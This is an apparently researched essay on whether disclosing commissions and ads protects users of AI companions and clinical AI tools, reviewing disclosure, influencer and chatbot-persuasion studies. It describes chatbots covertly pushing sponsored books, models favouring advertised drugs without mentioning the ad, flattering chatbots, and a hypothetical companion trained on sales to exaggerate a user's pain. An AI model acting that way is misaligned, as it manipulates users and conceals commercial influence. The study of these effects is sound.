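People may follow advice they distrust to avoid offending the adviser. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) studied this through three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment in which both sides had money at stake. Once a doctor has mentioned earning a fee from a treatment, a patient who declines it may seem to be accusing the doctor of bias. Without the disclosure, the patient could have said no for any number of reasons. Disclosure can therefore lower trust in the advice while raising the pressure to accept it.

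In earlier experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), the same researchers found that the pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser didn't know that the listener had seen it, when the listener could decide in private, and when the listener could change their mind later. All four conditions are practical to arrange. For instance, a hospital could mail a letter before the appointment instead of having the doctor announce the payment in person.

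A warm, personal disclosure can therefore make a recommendation harder to refuse. A companion chatbot that says "I should be honest with you, I'd earn something from this" may seem more open than one that leaves the disclosure to a plain notice on the screen, but a user who then refuses also seems to question the companion's honesty. A notice from the app, followed by a day to decide, would probably put less pressure on the user.

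### When disclosure has improved advice

Real advisers can often refuse a conflict of interest, but those in the coin-jar experiment could not. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to reject it so that they would have nothing to declare, and the people they advised benefited. Advisers also tended to avoid conflicts when disclosure was voluntary, because they could then announce that they had none.

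This may be the best argument for disclosure. It changes the adviser's behavior, so the listener doesn't have to discount the advice. It could also explain why the doctors who had accepted less than $100 took less money in states with public posting. But it depends on the adviser caring more about looking independent than about the payment, which is less likely when the payment is large.

In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure led to less biased advice in settings with a strong norm of putting the client first. Disclosing a conflict seems to have reminded advisers of that duty instead of making them feel free to exaggerate. The same disclosure rule might therefore work better among doctors than among salespeople.

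Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) are sceptical about the encouraging results. They accept that norms, feedback and penalties may reduce the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Medical bias is often unintentional. According to The Hospitalist, doctors who work with industry see the payments as a sign of their impact and believe they are contributing expertise to new treatments. Because a doctor who thinks this way doesn't feel dishonest, a patient looking for signs of dishonesty won't find any.

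Their objection seems strongest against experiments on whether listeners can protect themselves. It is weaker against Sah and Loewenstein's finding on avoidance, because an adviser can turn down a payment without knowing whether it would have biased the advice. Overall, the experiments support disclosure more as a way to discourage payments than to help people correct for them.

### Which effects need a conscience

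Moral licensing in the ordinary sense requires someone who would otherwise feel guilty. There is no good reason to assume that a chatbot feels guilt, though a model trained on human writing might imitate the behaviour. Researchers could test this by telling a model that the app will display a commission notice, then checking whether it recommends the sponsored mattress more strongly. Moral licensing can certainly affect the operator's employees. For example, a product manager who has approved a large, clear notice may feel more comfortable asking for a stronger sales pitch.

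Strategic exaggeration can arise from a reward alone, without anyone at the company deciding to exaggerate. Suppose a disclosure notice cuts mattress sales from ten per hundred suggestions to eight. If the operator trains the companion on its sales figures, training will favour whatever wording or timing brings sales back to ten. The companion might learn to describe the user's back pain more urgently, or to raise the subject late at night.

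Weak discounting happens in the listener's mind, so it can occur with any kind of adviser. It may be worse with a chatbot. Users can imagine money tempting a doctor, but a companion has no money of its own, so they might conclude that the commission couldn't have affected what it said and overlook the operator's conflict of interest.

The pressure to comply depends on whether the user cares what the adviser thinks of them. Few people would worry about insulting a search engine, but someone who has talked to the same AI companion for months might, even if they know it can't be hurt. If so, relational trust would make disclosure less effective where users need it most. However, none of the experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain described here involved an AI adviser.

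The operator would have to be the one to avoid the conflict of interest, because a chatbot doesn't choose who pays. An operator that sells friendship might well give up a $120 commission per mattress rather than show a notice reminding users that their chatbot friend earns commission. An operator that depends on commissions for most of its income would probably accept the notice and try to make it dull.

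For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a professional norm is training or an instruction to put the user first, neither of which requires a conscience. In earlier tests with sponsored flights, such instructions reduced paid recommendations in many models but barely affected a few. The norm is also less secure than a doctor's because the operator can rewrite the instruction at any time.

### AI tools for clinicians funded by drug advertising

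Drug companies can now advertise inside AI tools that doctors use to choose treatments. The largest example is OpenEvidence, a medical search service that is free for US clinicians. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) reports that the company earns its money from drug advertising, at an annual rate that had passed $100 million. OpenEvidence can tailor ads to each clinician's specialty and interests. Its main competitor, UpToDate, doesn't sell advertising, according to EMARKETER.

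*OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, summarises a study of how clinicians use the OpenEvidence service. More than 950,000 clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third of the questions concerned treatment, where drug advertisers have most to gain. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's field, so many users may not have been well placed to judge the answers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

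OpenEvidence states that its ads and answers come from unconnected systems and that advertisers can't influence the answers. The ad appears while the answer loads, for a few seconds, then disappears. This keeps the two apart on the screen, but it also means the ad and its label are gone when the doctor reads the answer and decides what to prescribe. The ad might still influence the doctor, even if it doesn't affect the answer. Patients don't see the ad or its label. Because advertisers pay a software company, the money probably wouldn't appear under the doctor's name in Open Payments.

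A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 suggests that separating ads from answers matters. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes how Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues gave 12 general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In some trials they placed a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it. The ad didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. It mostly changed which acceptable treatment the models chose, so a doctor checking whether the answer was medically sound would usually have found nothing wrong.

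*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports results by company for the model versions available in February 2026. The ad raised the rate at which models chose the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points in Google's three models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from zero to 100%. When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the ad.

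The models in this experiment read an ad that described the drug, but they had no instructions to recommend it or favour its sponsor. An operator could therefore bias its answers by accident, by letting ad text into the material the model reads. OpenEvidence says it keeps its ads out of that material, so the results don't show that its answers are biased. But they give hospitals a good reason to test the company's claim by comparing answers with and without advertising.

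There is still little evidence from products in actual use. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health chatbots, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. Models can also favour a brand that hasn't paid for the recommendation. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports a study in which five models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient.

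OpenEvidence is also moving closer to where doctors order drugs. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that in early December the company let all US hospitals connect the tool to their electronic health records for free.

Federal prosecutors have already pursued a case over paid recommendations in health-record software. In 2020 the records company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, including allegations that it took kickbacks from an opioid maker. In return, it had built alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe more of the type of painkiller the maker sold. Drug ads aimed at doctors are generally legal, but Practice Fusion had sold influence over its software's clinical advice. The Anti-Kickback Statute applied even though the recommendation came from a program rather than a doctor.

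## Advertising by people whom audiences feel they know

Many people trust media figures they have never met. Someone who watches the same YouTuber every evening may come to see them as a friend, though the YouTuber doesn't know the viewer exists. Researchers have studied these bonds for decades, and some have tested whether a sponsorship label still works on people who feel such a bond. The mattress buyer's trust also comes from months of friendly contact, so these studies may fit that case better than research on doctors does.

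### Parasocial relationships

The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to explain how audiences became attached to radio and television performers. They called the feeling "intimacy at a distance", and *Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* applies the phrase to children's favourite video makers. Parasocial interaction is the illusion of being in contact with the performer during a programme. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided sense of friendship that continues after the programme ends, for instance when a follower thinks about an influencer before going to sleep.

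*Beyond likes* (Breves, Liebers and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in people's relationships with media figures, from a first impression through growing familiarity and closeness to a feeling of commitment. People reach the later stages over time, and only after many good experiences with the media figure.

Researchers usually measure the bond with a questionnaire. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, asked Dutch children whether they wanted to meet a certain YouTuber, wanted to be like him and would be sorry if he stopped making videos. They averaged the answers to five such questions on a scale from 1 to 6. Other researchers compare an influencer's followers with non-followers, which is easier but less reliable. PsyPost's *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers persuasive power, study suggests* describes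 a study of 190 women in which the followers of a Romanian influencer reported no stronger bond with her than the other women did.

### The persuasion knowledge model

In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the main theory of how people respond to advertising. Over their lives, people learn how others try to persuade them, and they use this persuasion knowledge to cope with new attempts. Realising that a message is an advertisement can change what it means to them. For example, a viewer might take a funny video about somebody's dinner as entertainment until they realise it is advertising fish sticks.

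On this theory, a sponsorship label protects people if they notice it, recognise the content as advertising and understand that it is meant to sell them something. They then become more sceptical, think less of the product and are less likely to buy it. But people who recognise persuasion don't always resist it.

Attachment to an influencer could make a disclosure label less effective in two ways. A devoted viewer might be too absorbed in the video to notice the label, which a larger label could fix. Or the viewer might understand the label and still think well of the ad, reasoning that the influencer has to earn a living and would never recommend something bad. Improving the label's size or wording would do little to change that reasoning.

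### Noticing and understanding a label

Placement greatly affects whether people see a label. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) tested labels on online native ads. According to Netimperative, eye-tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the page, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed one in an outlined box in the middle of the story. Readers were seven times more likely to identify the article as paid content if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it said "brand voice" or "presented by".

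Many people who notice the word "sponsored" don't understand that it means paid advertising, according to earlier research cited by Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017). Boerman and van Reijmersdal used a much plainer label, which told children that the brand was paying the YouTuber to advertise in his video. It filled the screen for ten seconds before the video began. Of the 58 children who saw it, 79.3% remembered some text on a black screen, but only 48.3% could say what it was about.

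Labels also have more effect when people don't already know what they disclose. Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, put the word "Sponsored" on Facebook posts from either a celebrity or a brand. The label activated persuasion knowledge only for the celebrity's post, presumably because people already know why a brand posts about itself. A companion chatbot is more like the celebrity, since its suggestions don't look like advertising.

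### What recognition does to attitudes

People generally think less of an ad once they recognise it as one, and Wojdynski and Evans found that they also think less of the brand and the publisher. But labels affect attitudes less than they affect recognition. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels in television, blogs, games and other media. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference.

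The last two columns below convert these correlations into rough percentages, assuming that half the audience saw a label and that half counts as scoring high on each outcome.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | High scorers with a label | High scorers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the advertising | 0.255 | 63% | 37% |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | 63% | 37% |
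| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | 56% | 44% |
| Finding the source or message credible | −0.132 | 43% | 57% |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | 45% | 55% |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 (not significant) | 49% | 51% |

The effect in the last row, which matters most for the mattress buyer, is close to zero. It also comes from by far the largest sample, 137,601 people, so the usual labels probably don't have a large average effect on what people intend to do. Labels may still change some purchases, because the studies varied a good deal and measured intentions, not sales.

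Recognising an ad mainly helped people remember the brand, which the advertiser may welcome, whereas understanding that the ad aimed to persuade them lowered their opinion of the brand. Labels that mentioned this aim had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding, compared with 0.203 for other labels, though the higher figure is based on only six results. On this evidence, "This companion has been told to recommend this mattress" should work better than "Sponsored".

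Readers' reactions also depend on the kind of payment disclosed. *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020) found that readers accepted a review as readily when the reviewer disclosed a free product as when there was no disclosure. They trusted the reviewer less after learning of a payment or a sales commission, and the commission also made them think worse of the brand. An operator that earns 8% of each mattress sale therefore has a reason to describe the commission in vaguer terms.

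Two newer meta-analyses cover influencer marketing more broadly. Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, combined 1,531 results from 251 papers. The strongest influence on followers' attitudes and engagement was their social identity, which includes a sense of belonging to the influencer's community. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on disclosure, but they expected it to help influencers by making them seem honest. Eisend and colleagues had expected the opposite. Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, combined 135 experiments and found that influencers were more persuasive than celebrities or brands' own posts, largely because people found them credible and attractive.

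### Whether attachment weakens the label

The children's study is one of the few experiments to measure both attachment and disclosure. Boerman and van Reijmersdal showed 112 children aged 8 to 12 a three-and-a-half-minute video in which a popular Dutch YouTuber cooks fish sticks with his girlfriend and repeatedly calls them healthy. About half the children saw the label before the video.

Children who remembered the label correctly were better at recognising the advertising and understanding that the video was meant to sell fish sticks. The researchers estimated that this understanding lowered children's opinion of the brand, on a six-point scale, by 0.99 points among those weakly attached to the YouTuber and by 0.63 points among those moderately attached. Among strongly attached children, the drop was 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. These children could apparently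 understand the sales pitch without holding it against the brand.

Attachment made no significant difference to how much the children wanted fish sticks for dinner. Understanding the video's purpose lowered this desire by an estimated 0.70 points, and the researchers found no sign that the YouTuber's fans were exempt. This result is more encouraging for disclosure, because a label that stops someone from buying a bad mattress is useful even if they still like the brand.

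Neither result is very secure. Only 28 children remembered the label correctly, and their average opinion of the brand was almost identical to that of children who saw no label (4.46 and 4.45). The effect for strongly attached children could plausibly be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.66, so the label may have affected them as much as it did moderately attached children. The researchers also tested several combinations of understanding and outcome, and attachment mattered in only one. Even "strong" attachment was modest, at 4 on the six-point scale, which meant answering "Yes, maybe" to the questions. Most of the children never or almost never watched this YouTuber.

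Other research points the same way. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe an experiment with a sponsored episode of *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. A disclosure made viewers less willing to accept Winfrey's claims about a product only if they didn't already find her highly credible. Credibility is probably much of what attachment adds, though the two aren't the same. In the interviews reported in *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, children were less sceptical of marketing by YouTubers they felt they knew well, and many said disclosures made little difference to what they thought of a product. One ten-year-old preferred YouTubers to television adverts because "you might know the person on YouTube".

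The best evidence on adults comes from Priska Breves and colleagues, who have compared influencers' followers with non-followers. In 2021 they reported that a stronger bond with the influencer didn't significantly change whether people recognised an ad, but led them to judge it more favourably. Disclosure also affected followers and non-followers differently.

Their 2025 experiment used a similar method with 220 German social media users. Participants saw five real influencers and were told to choose either one they followed or one they didn't. They then saw a fake sponsored post in which that influencer promoted an invented vegan chocolate bar. On seven-point scales, followers judged the ad more favourably than non-followers did (4.30 against 3.55) and were slightly more interested in buying the bar (2.97 against 2.60). The experiment didn't compare labelled posts with unlabelled ones, so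 it doesn't show how much a label would have changed followers' minds.

Breves and colleagues also tested romantic attachment, which some companion apps offer. Participants were no more interested in the chocolate bar when the influencer was of a gender they found attractive. But those who felt emotional love for the influencer tended to judge the ad more favourably and be more willing to buy, while physical attraction was not linked to either. If this holds for AI companions, an attractive avatar would matter less than months of affectionate conversation.

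Panwar, Kaur and Kaur surveyed 553 people who followed at least one influencer. Disclosure was associated with lower credibility, a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy, but these associations were weaker among people with strong parasocial relationships. This is consistent with the children's study, though a survey can't establish that the relationships caused the difference.

### When disclosure makes an influencer seem honest

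Disclosure can also increase trust, because an influencer who admits to being paid may seem more honest than one who hides it. MediaCat UK's *Study* describes research on Instagram influencer marketing by Weng Marc Lim, Kian Yeik Koay and Chee Wei Cheah, who concluded that clear and consistent disclosure can neutralise bad reactions to commercial content and strengthen the positive effect of parasocial relationships on the intention to buy. If so, disclosure would help the seller most with the followers who feel closest to the influencer.

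Two other studies found a similar benefit but did not show that it depends on attachment. *Effects of explicit sponsorship disclosure on user engagement* (2024) combined data from Facebook and Instagram with two online experiments, and found that explicit disclosure alerted users to the advertising but also won their favour by seeming transparent. Panwar and colleagues found that younger followers, from Generation Z, tended to see disclosure as authentic, while Generation Y followers were more sceptical.

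But a label can also damage the audience's bond with the person advertising. In an earlier experiment that Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite, a blunt, impersonal notice reading "Contains advertising!" increased children's dislike of the advertising in a YouTube video. That dislike made the YouTuber seem less trustworthy and weakened the children's sense of contact with them.

### Why the results conflict

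Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. A label confirms the suspicions of followers who already thought a post was paid, and the influencer gets credit for admitting it, but it disappoints followers who took the post for a sincere opinion. Suspicion has probably become more common as influencer advertising has spread, which would fit Eisend and colleagues' finding that labels have harmed opinions of brands less over the years.

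The studies also measure different outcomes. Disclosure might make a follower trust an influencer more, leave their opinion of the brand unchanged and still lead them not to buy, so studies could correctly report a positive effect, no effect or a negative effect depending on which outcome they measured. The decision to buy matters most for consumer protection, but most of the studies measure only opinions or intentions.

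Sample size is another problem. To find out whether attachment weakens a label, researchers have to compare the label's effect in attached and unattached people. If the two groups are the same size, the margin of error for this comparison is about twice that for the label's overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. Experiments with one or two hundred participants can easily miss a real difference or exaggerate one.

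Few of these participants were deeply attached. The average score for emotional love in the German experiment was 2.22 out of 7. Many Replika users, by contrast, report feeling closer to their companion than to almost anyone they know. The studies mostly compare weak bonds with slightly stronger ones, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for someone as attached as the mattress buyer.

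Attachment probably makes people judge a disclosed ad more kindly. The evidence that it stops a label from affecting purchases is much weaker, and the one experiment described here that tested this directly, with children and fish sticks, didn't find that effect.

### How a companion chatbot differs from an influencer

Unlike an influencer, who addresses a whole audience at once, an AI companion answers one person. Hwang and colleagues identify the ability to "talk back" as the key difference between AI agents and the media figures of older parasocial research. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, argue that chatbots create an illusion of two-way communication while the relationship remains one-sided. They gave four models 368 messages of the kind people write to AI companions, such as telling the chatbot that only it understands them. All four models reinforced the bond much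 more often than they set limits on it. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The mattress buyer can also ask the companion whether the commission influenced its advice, whereas a follower who doubts a post labelled "paid partnership" can only reread it. An honest answer would make the disclosure far more useful than any label, but a reassuring one could undo it just as the user becomes suspicious, which is when protection should begin according to the persuasion knowledge model.

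An AI companion's memory and adaptation to the user make its paid recommendations look less like advertising. An influencer recommends the same mattress to a million people, and a follower can see that the recommendation isn't personal. A companion can mention the backache the user described in March and the row with a neighbour that kept them awake last week. Even a user who reads the disclosure label may feel that the advice is about them and the payment is incidental.

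An influencer's followers can also object publicly. Under a sponsored post for a mattress, they can point out that it is the third one the influencer has promoted this year, or that theirs sagged after six months. These comments give other readers persuasion knowledge they might not have. In a private chat with an AI companion, nobody else sees the recommendation, and the user can't tell whether the companion suggested the same mattress to everyone with a sore back.

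However, a companion may have less influence than a human influencer in some ways. It has never used the products it recommends, and most users know that. Moji Barari and colleagues found that human influencers were more persuasive than virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. The Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025) summarises a study of one such character, Lil Miquela. Across more than 48,000 comments, sponsorship disclosures were associated with more positive reactions, but in an experiment, posts without sponsorship produced a stronger parasocial response. These findings are only a partial guide to companions, because Lil Miquela posts to a large audience and doesn't hold regular conversations with each follower.

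The findings about noticing and wording should carry over best, because they depend more on the reader's attention and vocabulary than on who is speaking. A label beside the mattress suggestion should work better than one at the top of the screen, and the word "advertising" better than a euphemism. Attached users will probably also judge a companion's paid suggestion more kindly than strangers would, since people report parasocial feelings towards chatbots on similar questionnaires.

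It is conjecture that the trust users develop in a companion chatbot cancels a label's effect, that it does so more completely than with influencers, or that a companion would gain trust by admitting to a commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's intent roughly halved its persuasive effect, but their participants had only just encountered it.

None of the studies described here varied both disclosure and a person's attachment to a conversational AI. Researchers can't randomly assign people an eight-month friendship with a chatbot, but they could adapt the German method by assigning existing companion users to talk to either their own companion or an unfamiliar one. Both would recommend the same product, with or without a disclosure label, and participants would spend real money. If the label reduced purchases from the unfamiliar chatbot but not from the user's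 own companion, that would be strong evidence that disclosure doesn't work when users personally trust the AI.

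## Experiments on disclosure in AI conversations

Researchers have tested several kinds of disclosure on people talking to a persuasive chatbot. Notices that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect, and a sponsorship label had little or none. Showing people the chatbot's instructions, known as an intent disclosure, cut its persuasive effect by about half. Nearly all the participants were new to the chatbot, so these results apply better to shopping assistants than to companion chatbots.

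### Choosing a book with a chatbot

Salvi and colleagues ran the most realistic test of a sponsorship label. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and told them they would receive it. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books it displayed to be "sponsored". These books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

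Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
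| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change sponsored choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised them 38.8 percentage points above their level on the search page. The label and warning removed 5.7 of those points, about 15% of the gap, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Based on the study's standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a 12.5-point reduction, about a third of the gap, to a 1-point increase. The unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

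The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people scored zero for this reason. Only 22.3% of those who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books these participants named were sponsored.

Oddly, the score reached only 35.1% when the sponsored books carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have felt that promotion wasn't "bias" if they had been warned about it.

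The chatbot that concealed its aim sold significantly fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them at full strength under a label. An operator interested only in sales would therefore do better to accept the label and keep the strong pitch. This makes a labelling rule easy to comply with, mainly because the rule gives buyers little protection.

### The books without a label

The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books and described them at greater length than the alternatives, by an average of 67 words for the chatbot with no label, 64 for the labelled one and 29 for the one that hid its aim. They also played down the alternatives, adding caveats to some and describing others in a flat line or two. Users chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbot used these tactics more. The link may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each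 conversation.

If playing down the alternatives does drive choices, a label on the sponsored product won't stop it. The word "Sponsored" beside a mattress wouldn't mark an AI companion's claim that giving up coffee rarely helps with sleep. The labels also didn't make the models more restrained, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points with each persuasive one. Since only about a third had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means roughly one in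 seven of them changed their minds.

The fall was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had faced a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. That conclusion seems too strong. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book worth around seven dollars, so many of them may not have cared much which book they got.

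People may revise their views more readily when a correction addresses what the chatbot said. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Salvi's debriefing revealed who had been promoting the book but gave participants no reason to think the book was bad.

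The book experiment did not measure relational trust. Participants typically spent about 11 minutes on the whole task and had never used the chatbot before. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could strengthen the persuasion or make people more sceptical. The persuasive chatbots also went further than the largest assistants openly do. Qiu and Mei found that the major systems keep a visible boundary between ads and answers.

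### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure in politics. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation about one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed it to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They told all participants that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

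One group saw no notice. A second group saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same notice, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot behaved identically in all three groups.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI-identity notice and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI-identity notice. Of the participants who saw that notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it told them nothing new, since 98% or 99% of every group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Among the people who saw no notice, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

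An AI-identity notice could matter more to people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field study by Xueming Luo and colleagues as evidence that customers can react sharply when they learn who or what is selling to them. A user who has chosen to talk to an AI companion every night for eight months won't react that way, because they already know it is an AI.

The intent disclosure worked much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Compared with people who saw no disclosure, those who saw it were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier and sent slightly more messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues.

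Even so, about half the effect remained among people who had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them and hide it. The disclosure could work better in ordinary life, where people can refuse to talk to such a chatbot, or worse, because someone who sees the same card every night may stop reading it.

This experiment measured how warmly people felt towards the chatbot after a single short conversation. A 5-point drop in warmth towards a chatbot they had just met is weak evidence of how the mattress buyer would feel about a companion of eight months.

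Teaching people about AI in advance might also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a modest effort gave some protection. But general knowledge about AI wouldn't tell a user which recommendations someone had paid for.

### Why the two results differ

The gap between these results is too large to be due to chance. If the label had halved the chatbot's influence on book choices, sponsored choices would have fallen to about 42%. The actual figure was 55.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. But the two experiments differed in many ways besides the wording of the disclosure.

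Wording probably explains part of the difference. People have learned to skim past the familiar word "sponsored," while the intent disclosure stated exactly what the chatbot would argue and how. The book buyers did have a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, but no description of its methods and no suggestion that it was hiding something.

The order to hide the goal may have been the most damaging line on the card, since it made the chatbot look dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so they can't separate that line's effect from the rest. If a law required operators to publish their chatbots' instructions, operators would presumably delete that line, and the remaining disclosure might have a smaller effect.

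A much shorter warning has also made an AI less persuasive about politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT over three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A brief message saying that the AI was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. People who read the message pushed back more and were less receptive. But ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, so the warning helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. A disclosure that makes people distrust an AI companion could likewise lead them to reject its sensible advice to see a doctor.

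The studies also measured different outcomes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions on a sliding scale, so halving the persuasion would halve the measured change, whereas someone choosing between products either picks the sponsored one or doesn't. Suppose a reader would rate two novels equally, and the chatbot's pitch puts the sponsored one 10 points ahead. If a disclosure cuts that lead to 5 points, the reader still chooses the sponsored novel. A disclosure could therefore weaken the chatbot's influence on opinions without changing many purchases.

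People may also find it easier to resist an argument about politics than one about an unfamiliar book. Most adults have heard something about taxes or immigration and can think of an objection. The book buyers knew little about most of the titles, and the researchers had asked them not to look them up online. Outside an experiment, checking other sources is one of the most useful things a person can do after noticing a label.

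The book buyers also had little reason to resist. They weren't paying, and the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, so ignoring the label was fairly sensible. Someone spending $1,500 on a mattress has more reason to be careful. But having a reason to resist can't be the whole explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked better on people who had opposed the policy from the start, who had the most reason to resist.

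None of the experiments described here has tried an intent disclosure on a purchase. The obvious next test is to add the intent disclosure to the book experiment, along with a version that leaves out the order to conceal.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Clear warnings don't always work, even when they describe what the chatbot does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. It ran on GPT-4o and was told to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

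The AI-identity notice again had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and be less inclined to use it again. But they didn't reliably change how right people felt they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between what people think of an AI system and how much it influences them. The evidence for the gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings lowered one measure of trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09. But the margins of error for the second measure include reductions of about 0.2, so the warnings could have reduced the chatbot's influence as much as they reduced trust. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment also can't show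 how much influence there was to remove.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring relational trust. Participants reported whether the chatbot had made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and none of the warnings significantly changed their answers. People could evidently judge a chatbot less objective and still feel that it cared about them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through that feeling, which a warning about accuracy would not address. If an AI companion's recommendations work the same way, a user might read the commission notice, believe it and still buy the mattress. However, these feelings came from a conversation of only eight turns.

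### Ads inside ordinary replies

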